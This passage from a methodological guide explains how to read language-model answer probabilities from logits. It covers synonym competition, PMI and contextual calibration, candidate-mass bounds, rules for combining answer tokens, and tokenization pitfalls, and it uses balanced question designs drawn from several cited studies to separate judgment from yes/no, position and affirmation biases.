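"Computer" holds 0.24 of 0.46, so $f_a$ is 0.52. "Calculator" has no synonyms in the example, so $f_b$ is 1. The last term is therefore −0.65, which turns 0.43 into −0.22. If both answers lose the same fraction to other forms, the term is zero and the logit difference is correct. "Yes" and "No" have similar sets of variants, so part of the error may cancel. There is less reason to expect this for "test" and "real", since a model has many other ways to say that a message is real.

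### Correcting for how common an answer is

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability it has in a similar context without the question. They called the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI_{DC}}(x, a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short text that indicates only the kind of answer expected, usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". This is a version of the earlier correction for generally likely answers, with the context fitted to the task. It allows a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" to score higher than a common one.

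These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-2 and the 2021 version of GPT-3. Holtzman and colleagues tested eight model sizes on 16 sets of questions. Their score was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a test of elementary science. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier ARC science questions. The researchers suspect that those questions favour stock phrases, which the correction penalises.

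"Surface Form Competition" tested whether competition between wordings was the cause by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. It scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored text is then the same for every option, so the options no longer compete with other wordings. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, which makes the answer about 55 times less likely. In the reversed direction, the log-probability was about −12 with either wording.

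That example shows how much the wording of an answer can matter. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that competition was the main reason plain probabilities did badly. Plain scoring did better on the reversed questions in four of the eight models, equally well in one and worse in three, including the two largest. However, the reversed sentences may be less natural, which could have hidden part of a real improvement.

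A more basic limitation is that the correction does not depend on which strings mean the same thing. In the spreadsheet example, suppose "computer" has a probability of 0.0008 after the short context and "calculator" has 0.0012. The ratios are then 300 for "computer" and 250 for "calculator", so the right answer scores higher. If the two prior probabilities are swapped, the ratios are 200 and 375, and the wrong answer leads by a wider margin than before the correction. "PC" takes the same share of the probability in both cases. The correction helps when the option that lost probability to synonyms also happens to be rare, as "whirlpool bath" is.

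Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) add in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the division creates a new kind of competition. An answer that suits many questions is already likely before the model sees a question, so the division lowers its score even when it is correct.

### When competition can't change the winner

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave surface form competition a precise definition. For each option $a_i$, let $G_i$ be the set of all strings that express the same answer, including $a_i$ itself. The amount of competition is the probability that falls on the other members of these sets:

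$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_i \big[P(G_i \mid x) - P(a_i \mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can list every synonym of every option, so a researcher can't compute the competition directly, but it is easy to bound. The sets have a total probability of at most 1, and the options account for the candidate mass $m$ of it, so the competition is at most $1-m$.

The same reasoning shows when the winner is safe. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top two options. In the worst case, everything outside the candidate set belongs to synonyms of the runner-up, whose total would then be $p_2 + 1 - m$. The winner can't change if

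$$1 - m < p_1 - p_2$$

In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" wins whatever the remaining tokens mean. In the spreadsheet example, the remaining probability is 0.46 and the gap is only 0.06, so the test can't guarantee which answer wins. With exactly two options, $m = p_1 + p_2$ and the condition simplifies to $p_1 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, so counting synonyms can't change the winner if the leading answer has more than half of the total probability.

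The proof assumes that no option is the beginning of another. If the options are "2" and "200" and the tokenizer starts both with the same token, a reply of "200" counts towards both, and the candidate mass can exceed 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues found such overlaps in at most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they used.

The bound guarantees which answer the model favours, but not how strongly. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the renormalised value for the winning answer is 0.61, but its true share could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. A researcher who only needs to know which answer the model favours can stop once the condition holds, but comparing degrees of preference across prompts requires a total probability close to 1.

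### Mass and accuracy can move in opposite directions

The simplest way to raise the mass is to list the options in the prompt and include a solved example. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three sets of questions. The table gives their results for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, with one solved example in each prompt. Guessing would get 20% right. The "safe" column gives the share of questions where the bound rules out a change of winner.

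| Model | Options in prompt | Candidate mass | Safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | no | 1.6% | 0% | 57.4% |
| OPT 30B | yes, with letters | 97.3% | 54.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | no | 4.6% | 1.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3 davinci | yes, with letters | 98.5% | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | no | 9.5% | 5.0% | 69.0% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | yes, with letters | 99.5% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | no | 13.6% | 11.6% | 71.4% |
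| text-davinci-003 | yes, with letters | 99.95% | 100% | 79.4% |

Listing the options solved the problem of synonyms in nearly every question for the two instruction-tuned models at the bottom, and their accuracy rose. (FLAN-T5's training data included CommonsenseQA, so its scores are inflated.) The base models at the top lost accuracy. OPT 30B fell from well above chance to slightly below it, even though the probability it gave the answer choices rose from under 2% to 97%.

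The switch to letters, which some models fail to link to the answers, might explain part of that drop, but it doesn't explain all of it. When the prompt listed the options without letters and the researchers scored the full answer text, OPT 30B still reached only 35.4%, with a mass of 75.8%.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why mass and accuracy can diverge. On MMLU, showing the models a list of options with no question raised the average mass from 0 to 67%. Adding a question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points but accuracy by about 12. A model can learn from the list which strings are acceptable, but it needs the question to choose between them. A high candidate mass is therefore evidence that the model has understood the answer format, but little evidence that it knows the answer.

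In these experiments, Holtzman's correction raised accuracy in nearly every setting where the prompt left out the options. But with lettered options and no solved example, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 63.8% to 54.0%. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise using the correction with base models and unlisted options, and plain probabilities with instruction-tuned models and lettered options. The models they tested are several generations old, but modern chat models are instruction-tuned, so the advice to use plain probabilities is more likely to apply to them.

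### Combining several forms into one score

A researcher who wants to count several forms of an answer has to combine their logits. Recent work uses at least three rules besides scoring a single token. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of tokens that stand for two answers, with $|A|$ and $|B|$ members.

$$D_{\text{sum}} = \log \sum_{t \in A} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in B} e^{z_t}$$

$$D_{\text{max}} = \max_{t \in A} z_t - \max_{t \in B} z_t$$

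$$D_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} z_t - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} z_t$$

Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, use the sum in a system that judges whether statements about an image are true. It adds the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and the first two with a leading space, does the same for "False", and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. They grouped the forms to reduce the influence of tokenization. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, applies the same rule to moral judgements but combines different words, with "Acceptable" and "Yes" on one side and "Unacceptable" and "No" on the other, each with and without a capital. This is reasonable because the question in the prompt is "is this action acceptable?", and either word would answer it. If the question were "is this action unacceptable?", "Yes"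 would have to move to the other side.

In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether an answer it gave earlier is correct. They compare the highest logit among four forms of "True" with the highest among four forms of "False". In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the mean instead of the maximum. Their experiments alter individual parts of a network and measure the effect on its true-or-false verdicts.

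The rules can disagree even about which answer is ahead. Suppose a model splits its affirmative replies among "Yes" (0.22), "yes" (0.14) and "Correct" (0.12), but begins nearly all its negative replies with "No" (0.30) and very few with "no" (0.02).

| Rule | Score, affirmative minus negative | Converted to a probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" against "No" only | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | −0.31 | 0.42 |
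| Sum | +0.41 | 0.60 |
| Mean | +0.69 | 0.67 |

The affirmative tokens have a total probability of 0.48, and the negative tokens have 0.32. The maximum rule still gives "no" because it uses only the most probable token for each answer, which is "No" at 0.30 and "Yes" at 0.22.

Only one token can come next, so the probability that the model produces any of several forms of an answer is the sum of their probabilities. The sum is therefore the right rule for estimating how likely the model is to affirm something, provided each form expresses the answer. The log of the ratio between the two sets' sums gives their log-odds. Using the maximum probability in each set has the advantage that a long list of unlikely forms on one side hardly affects it, but it ignores other forms that the model would often use.

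When a single form dominates on each side, the sum and the maximum nearly agree. Even when no form dominates, the sum of $n$ exponentials lies between the largest one and $n$ times the largest one. With four forms per answer, the two scores therefore differ by at most $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so choosing one over the other can reverse the result only when it is close.

The mean is much less stable than the sum. If the researcher adds "YES", which has a probability of 0.0001, to the affirmative set, the affirmative total rises only from 0.48 to 0.4801. The mean score falls from +0.69 to −1.14, because the new token has a very low logit and counts as much as each of the others. A researcher using the mean would then conclude that the model favours "no". Ahmad and colleagues look mainly at how the score changes when they alter the network. A mean is more defensible for this because it is linear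 in the logits, so a shift in each token's logit translates simply into a shift in the score. But it is a poor choice for measuring how strongly a model favours an answer.

### Spaces, capitals and split words

All these rules assume that the researcher has looked up the right tokens. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and " Yes" (with a leading space), each with its own logit. Which form is likely depends on the text before it. After "Answer:", an answer normally starts with a space, while a chat reply usually starts with a capital and no space. A script that looks up "yes" and "no" in either position may be comparing two tokens the model would almost never use there.

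Longer words may not have a token of their own. A tokenizer might split "Unacceptable" into "Un" and "acceptable", and the logit for "Un" then also covers "Unclear", "Unlikely" and anything else that starts with that token. If both candidates start with the same token, their first-token logits are identical and the difference is always 0. Researchers can avoid this by running each candidate through the tokenizer before the experiment and replacing any that splits. They can also score the full string, but this introduces the length problem described earlier.

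Duplicate tokens also need to be removed. If two forms of an answer are each split into several tokens and share the first one, a sum over the forms counts that token twice. Yeom and colleagues discard repeated tokens before applying their rule, although a repeat would not change a maximum.

Translation makes split words much harder to avoid. Yeom and colleagues tested ten open-weight models in six languages. All ten tokenizers encode "True" and "False" as single tokens, but in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least eight of the tokenizers split one or both words of the translated pair into several tokens. Scoring only the first token would have made the languages incomparable, because it would have covered a whole word in English but only a fragment of one in Hindi. The researchers kept the English words as targets and translated only the instructions.

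This makes the token comparison uniform, but a model that reads its instructions in Hindi has to answer in English. The researchers acknowledge that the English labels may contribute to the differences they found between languages. Most of these differences were modest, and the language of the instruction changed the average calibration error by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one correct French answer got a "True" score of 1.00 with English or French instructions and below 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. That is a change of more than 12 in log-odds, far more than the choice between sum and maximum could produce. This example shows that using the same tokens in every language doesn't make the readings equivalent, though it doesn't show how often such large changes happen.

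Pasa and colleagues checked their groups of answer tokens only on English data. On the same images, their system got 94.9% of items right in English and 90.4% in Arabic. They blame the gap mainly on having tuned nothing in Arabic. They ran no experiment to isolate the effect of the answer tokens, and at least one Arabic error involved a mistranslated statement, so the tokens may explain little of the gap.

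### A space before the letter

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures how 15 open-weight models are affected by the handling of the space after "Answer:" in a multiple-choice prompt. If the prompt ends at the colon, the researcher scores letters that include the space, such as " D". If the prompt already contains the space, the researcher scores the bare letters. The text looks the same either way, but in Llama 3.1's vocabulary " D" is token 423 and "D" is token 35. Published studies have used both conventions, and Hugging Face's Lighteval uses different ones for different datasets.

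All 15 models got more MMLU questions right when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two. Most of the gains were 2 percentage points or less. The table shows accuracy (in per cent) and expected calibration error (in percentage points) for four of the models. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

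| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first among the 15 models with the bare letter, but Qwen 2.5 72B overtook it when the space was included. Including the space improved calibration in most models, by a factor of four or more in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, but made it slightly worse in a few, including the largest Llama. The choice can affect the accuracy of large models too. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy rose by more than 11 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage.

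The effect on Llama 3.1 8B persisted with five solved examples in the prompt, a different order of options, and brackets around the letters. It disappeared with numbered options, because the tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the two conventions are identical. When the model reasoned in writing before choosing a letter, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

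The likely reason is that prompts ending in a separate space are unusual in training data, though the experiments don't test this directly. *Mind the Gap* recommends scoring the space together with the letter, which is sensible for prompts that end in "Answer:". A leading space may not be right in other positions, so at the start of a chat reply the researcher should check which form the model uses. For research on beliefs, the sensitivity matters more than the exact recommendation. If a stray space can change accuracy by 2 points and calibration by a factor of five, a small difference in log-odds between two studies may be due to differences in their code.

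### Reading a result when the mass is low

The candidates may still hold only a small share of the probability. The most likely tokens usually show where the rest has gone, which determines the remedy. If they are other spellings or synonyms of the answers, the researcher can add them to the candidate sets. If they are openings such as "The" or "Based", the answer comes later, and the researcher needs to read the logits at a later position. Tokens that make no sense as a reply suggest a mistake in the template or a base model that isn't following the format.

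Words such as "Maybe", "Unclear" or "Sorry" may be the model's real response, so it is better to report their probability separately.

The relative probabilities of candidate answers can be informative even when their total probability is low. In the CommonsenseQA experiment, OPT 30B put under 2% of its probability on the options, but its ranking of them was still right 57% of the time, nearly three times the rate of guessing. That accuracy could be measured only because the questions had known answers. When nobody knows the answer, as with what a model believes about its own prompt, a researcher who relies on low-mass readings should first show that they work on questions with known answers in the same format.

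Low probability mass on the candidate answers is most misleading when comparing prompts. Suppose that after one prompt a model gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.30, for a logit difference of +0.69. After a second, more conversational prompt, it gives "Yes" 0.10, "No" 0.30 and "I" 0.50, and every reply beginning with "I" continues "I think so". The model affirms the proposition 60% of the time in both cases, but the logit difference falls to −1.10 because most of the affirmative replies now begin with a token outside the candidate set. Someone who recorded only the logit difference would wrongly conclude that the model's belief had changed, because the only sign of the problem is the fall in candidate mass from 0.90 to 0.40.

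Dropping the low-mass prompts would avoid this error, but it can make the model's beliefs look firmer than they are. A model may be most likely to hedge or explain itself on questions where it has no clear answer, so the remaining prompts would be the ones on which it was most decided.

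## How answer words, labels and order shift the result

Even when the candidate tokens hold nearly all the probability, a model may favour "Yes" for reasons unrelated to what it believes. Suppose a prompt contains a message and ends with "Is this message a test? Answer yes or no." The model may favour "yes" because it judges that the message is a test, but also because it prefers the word "yes" to "no", prefers whichever option comes first in the prompt, or tends to agree with any claim it is asked about. A single reading combines the judgment with the other three influences. Together, those three make up the answer prior, which is the model's preference for an answer regardless of the question's content.

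A model may favour "yes" because of a tendency to affirm or a bias towards the word itself. A prompt can separate the two by telling the model to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, since only the tendency to affirm would then lead it to favour "A".

### Asking the question both ways

The simplest correction is to ask the opposite question as well. Assume that the message must be either a test or a real request, and ask "Is this message a test?" and, in a separate run, "Is this message a real request?" Let $s$ be the part of the yes-minus-no logit difference that comes from judging the message a test, and $c$ the part that favours "Yes" in either case. The two readings are

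$$d_{\text{test}} = s + c, \qquad d_{\text{real}} = -s + c$$

Half the difference between them recovers the judgment, and half the sum recovers the bias:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{test}} - d_{\text{real}}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{d_{\text{test}} + d_{\text{real}}}{2}$$

If the readings are 2 and 1, then $s = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$. The model favours "Yes" for both questions, although the message can't be both a test and a real request. Based on the question about a test alone, the probability of "Yes" is 0.88. Removing the bias lowers it to 0.62, which only weakly favours a test.

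This calculation assumes that judgment and bias add up and that $c$ is the same for both questions. Two readings aren't enough to test these assumptions. If $c$ were 2 for the question about a test and 1 for the question about a real request, the readings would again be 2 and 1 even if $s$ were zero. A researcher can estimate $s$ from several pairs of wordings for the same message. If the estimates agree, the assumptions are more credible.

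The pair also can't show where the bias comes from, because $c$ combines the effects of the word, its position and the preference for affirming. This doesn't affect the estimate of $s$, but it matters to anyone trying to design a prompt with less bias.

### Two earlier corrections

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimated the answer prior by giving the model an input with no content. One of their prompts gave GPT-3 two short film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by a review to classify. When they replaced that last review with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% instead of the ideal 50%. Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then picks the larger result. With two answers, this is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the logit difference, here $\log(0.618/0.382)$,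 or 0.48. A review that had scored 60% positive would now be narrowly classified as negative.

Contextual calibration is named by analogy with zeroing a set of scales, not in the earlier sense of matching confidence to accuracy. The method resembles domain-conditional PMI, but it removes only the input and keeps the rest of the prompt.

The prior can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. Reordering four example reviews moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4%. When a negative example followed three positive ones, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but they had to re-estimate it whenever the examples, their order or the format changed.

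The bigger problem for measuring beliefs is finding a neutral input. "Is N/A the capital of Australia?" has a correct answer, no. A message that says only "N/A" looks more like a test than something a customer would send, so a model could sensibly favour "test" after it. Subtracting that preference would remove part of the judgment along with the bias. Asking both questions about the actual message avoids this problem.

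Models can also favour an option label such as "A" regardless of the text beside it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimate this preference by moving the answer texts between labels. Suppose that the log-probability of a label is the sum of a score for the text beside it, a score for the label itself and a constant shared by all the labels. With four options, four rotations put every text beside every label once. Averaged over the rotations, the texts contribute equally to all four labels, so any remaining difference comes from the labels, and the researcher subtracts it.

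Permutation also assumes that the effects on an option's score are additive, and a full rotation takes one run per option. If "A" always comes first on the page, permutation removes both a preference for the letter and a preference for the first position, but it can't separate the two. When the option texts are "yes" and "no", it doesn't remove a preference for affirming, because that preference stays with the text when the label changes.

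### Separating the word, the position and the preference for affirming

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured these influences separately in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The study collected about 1.35 million answers on 20 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because several models refused to answer the two about a vet.

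Huang estimated the probability of each answer from repeated samples rather than from logits. He gave each prompt to a model several times, usually between four and eight, at temperature 1, and counted how often each answer came up. As a check, he compared sampled answers with logits on two open-weight models. The temperature that best relates the two is 1 if they agree, and he got 1.00 for one model and 0.90 for the other. The biases should therefore also appear in logit readings, at least approximately.

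The basic comparison changes a single word, from "Do you APPROVE" to "Do you OPPOSE". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the greater-good course when "yes" expresses that support, as it does after "approve". Let $p_-$ be the same probability when "no" expresses it, as it does after "oppose". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the judgment and $b$ the bias towards "yes". Suppose a model says yes to "approve" 90% of the time and yes to "oppose" 70% of the time. Then $p_+$ is 0.9 and $p_-$ is 0.3, so $z$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.6. This is the same idea as the pair of questions above, except that the sum now gives the judgment and the difference gives the bias. The roles change because Huang codes each answer by the course of action it supports, not by whether it is "yes" or "no".

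He then varied the order in which the prompt lists the two words. Let $d_{\text{yf}}$ be the bias when "yes" comes first and $d_{\text{nf}}$ the bias when "no" does:

$$b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}}}{2}$$

The two parts add up to $d_{\text{yf}}$, the apparent bias that a researcher would find with the usual "yes or no" wording.

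The word part still combines a liking for the token "yes" with a liking for affirming. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". He crossed the verb, the meaning of the letters and the printed order, which gives eight versions of each question. For each answer, let $Y$ be +1 if the chosen letter means yes and −1 if it means no. Let $V$ be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", $G$ be +1 if "A" means yes and −1 if it means no, and $O$ be +1 if the prompt prints the yes option first and −1 otherwise. Averages over the eight versions then give

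$$\text{affirming} = E[Y], \quad \text{judgment} = E[VY], \quad \text{letter} = E[GY], \quad \text{position} = E[OY]$$

A model with a firm judgment and no biases would answer yes to one verb and no to the other, so its values of $Y$ would average zero. A model that always picked "A" or the first option would also average zero. Only a preference for answering yes makes $E[Y]$ positive. The same design works for logits if $Y$ is replaced by the logit of the letter that means yes minus the logit of the other letter. This version takes eight runs per question and no sampling.

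The table gives results for three models with reasoning off. All values lie between −1 and +1. Negative values mean a pull towards "no" in the "Apparent" and "Word" columns and towards the option listed last in the "Position" column.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
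| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

An apparent bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, averaged over the two verbs, when "yes" came first in the prompt. For most actions, it answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of them and when asked whether it opposed them. This came from a preference for the word "no" and for the option listed last, since the model showed almost no preference for denying when the answers were letters. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable than the others because only 43% of the planned sets of matched prompts produced a full set of usable answers.

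Luna would pass an ordinary test that compares "approve" with "oppose", but when the options were labelled with letters, it chose the affirmative one about 71% of the time with everything else balanced. The preference also appeared with other label pairs, such as numbers and plus and minus signs. It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42 across five pairs and three reasoning settings, and all 15 confidence intervals excluded zero.

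Luna showed no such preference with "yes" and "no", which is odd because "yes" also affirms. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancelled it out, or perhaps Luna only favours affirming when it answers with arbitrary labels. In a follow-up experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so that each version proposed a different course of action. Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word bias went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word bias grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The size of a bias, and in Luna's case its apparent source, therefore depends on how the researcher writes the opposite question.

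All 23 configurations had at least one bias that differed significantly from zero. After correction for the number of comparisons, 20 still had a significant bias larger than 0.05.

Even so, balancing the prompts seems to recover a stable judgment. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, with no options to choose from, and used other models to classify the replies. Across dilemmas, these decisions correlated with the balanced yes/no scores, with a median correlation of 0.87.

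### Why easy questions hide a bias

The same bias can have very different effects on answers, depending on how sure the model is. With $c = 1.5$ again, if $s$ is 0, the model answers yes to each question 82% of the time. If $s$ is 4, it answers yes to the question about a test 99.6% of the time and yes to the opposite question 8% of the time. Someone who asked each question eight times at $s = 4$ would get all 16 answers right about half the time, and might conclude that the model had no bias.

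Huang fits a curve with this property to each configuration:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm f}{w}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's judgment on a dilemma, which he estimates separately by having it rate the acceptability of both courses on numerical scales. The offset $f$ ($m$ in the paper) measures how far the wording pushes the answer, and $w$ ($s$ in the paper) measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as $\theta$ changes. In log-odds, this is the additive assumption behind the pair of questions, with $\theta/w$ as the judgment and $f/w$ as the bias. As this assumption predicts, the two wordings gave very different results for Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas where its ratings were close to a tie, and agreed where its ratings clearly favoured one course.

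A measured bias near zero can therefore mean that the model has little bias, that it had too few near-ties to show one, or that two biases partly cancelled. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its estimated offset was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.09), which is good evidence against a large bias in the choice of word. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, so its small average bias is weak evidence. The fit also suggests that a pull towards the first option partly cancelled a pull towards "no".

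Logits help here because they don't level off as probabilities do. With $s = 4$ and $c = 1.5$, the readings are 5.5 and −2.5, and the formula recovers the bias exactly.

Estimating a bias on one set of questions and subtracting it from another is risky, though. Huang used the fit for Haiku 4.5 to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at the yes/no answers. The average predictions were close (−0.44 against an observed −0.49 for the word, and −0.37 against −0.32 for position), but across individual dilemmas, predictions and results correlated at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. To correct the reading for a particular prompt, a researcher should measure the bias on that prompt.

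### True/False, Yes/No and solving first

The choice between "True or False" and "Yes or No" can matter as much as the order of the options. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to judge a proposed answer to each of 300 school maths problems, and scored its written replies. The table shows the percentage it got right when the proposed answer was correct.

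| Prompt | True or False | Yes or No | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the answer …?" | 75.67 | 49.00 | 26.67 |
| The same, told to solve the problem first | 80.33 | 80.00 | 0.33 |
| "The answer of the question is …" | 77.00 | 62.00 | 15.00 |
| The same, told to solve the problem first | 82.33 | 87.67 | −5.34 |

Every proposed answer in this table is correct, so 49% accuracy means the model said "Yes" at most 49% of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the model became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just became more likely to say "No".

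Results on wrong proposals help to separate the two. With "True or False", Gemma 7B accepted 98% of the correct proposals but also 90% of the wrong ones, so its near-perfect score on correct proposals mostly reflects a preference for "True". GPT-3.5, when told to solve the problem first, accepted 80% of the correct proposals and rejected 96% of the wrong ones. Calculation errors are enough to explain this difference without any preference for "False". A model that miscalculates will reject a correct proposal, but it will usually reject a randomly chosen wrong one too, and GPT-3.5 solved 79.6% of the same problems when asked for the answer directly.

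Solving the problem before answering nearly removed the effect of the answer words on questions and slightly reversed it on statements. The effects of reasoning varied more in Huang's study. Reasoning moved the apparent bias towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position bias from −0.13 to −0.02 but didn't detectably change the word bias. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low reasoning effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias barely changed, but its preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

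The kind of question probably explains part of this contrast. Working through a maths problem gives the model a definite answer, which makes $s$ large enough to outweigh the bias. A moral dilemma can stay close to a tie even after a lot of reasoning, so a small bias can still decide the answer. The models also didn't always reason when Huang asked them to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of its calls, and Luna wrote none in 60.5%.

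### Negative questions and other languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended this work to English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They collected 1.1 million written replies from eight models about as many as 105 short moral stories, and asked each question with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right". After plain questions, every one of the 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no". On average, a model was 22 percentage points less likely to express the same judgment when that took a "yes" than when it took a "no". (The paper reports half this difference, −0.11.)

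The lean varied by model, averaging −0.05 for GPT-6.1 sol and −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B in the paper's units. More than half of the variation came from particular pairings of model and language, so a single correction for each model or each language would not remove it.

Negative questions cause a different problem, because "yes" can have two meanings. In reply to "Do you not agree?", it may mean "I do agree" or "I don't agree". In Japanese, "hai" ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question normally confirms the negative. Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the judgment expressed in the full sentence. When "yes" is read as always affirming the term in the question, as in "yes, it was wrong", the first word and the judgment conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

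The table shows how often, on average, the eight models used "yes" and "no" in that way. The other languages use comparable constructions, and the study had no matching Japanese version of "Wasn't it wrong?"

| Question | English | French | German | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | – | 0.41 | 0.21 |
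| "Do you not agree?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The meaning of "yes" therefore depends on the construction, even within English, and on the model. When asked "Do you not oppose?" in Japanese, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly used "yes" to mean that they did oppose the action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 luna mostly used it to mean that they didn't.

Negating one of the two questions used to separate judgment from bias can give the wrong result, because "Yes" is an ambiguous answer to a negative question. Suppose a researcher asks "Is this message a test?" and "Is this message not a test?", and the model has $s = 2$ and no bias. If "Yes" to the second question means "it is not a test", the readings are 2 and −2, and the formula correctly gives $s = 2$. If "Yes" means "it is a test", both readings are 2, and the formula gives $s = 0$ and $c = 2$, so the whole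 judgment looks like bias. Using "Is this message a real request?" as the second question avoids the ambiguity because it contains no negation.

Another solution is to label complete statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", with letters and read the model's judgment from the letters. Across stories, these judgments correlated at 0.95 between plain and negative questions, compared with 0.73 for judgments read from "yes" and "no". Letters still have biases, though smaller ones. After plain questions, models tended to choose the second statement and the statement that repeated a word from the question. Reversing the order of the statements cancels only the preference for the second one. To measure whether a model takes a message for a test, a researcher would therefore offer "This message is a test" and "This message is a real request" in both orders after each of two questions, one that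 mentions a test and one that mentions a real request.

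## Whether the first token matches the written answer

Balancing the questions removes a bias towards "yes" or the letter "A", but the logits still cover only the first token of a reply, and the model may go on to give a different answer. To test for this, a researcher can let the model write its reply and check whether its answer matches the option with the highest logit.

### How the two come apart

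Let $p_t$ be the probability that the reply starts with token $t$, and $r_t(a)$ the probability that a reply starting with $t$ ends up choosing answer $a$. Then

$$P(\text{written answer is } a) = \sum_{t} p_t \, r_t(a)$$

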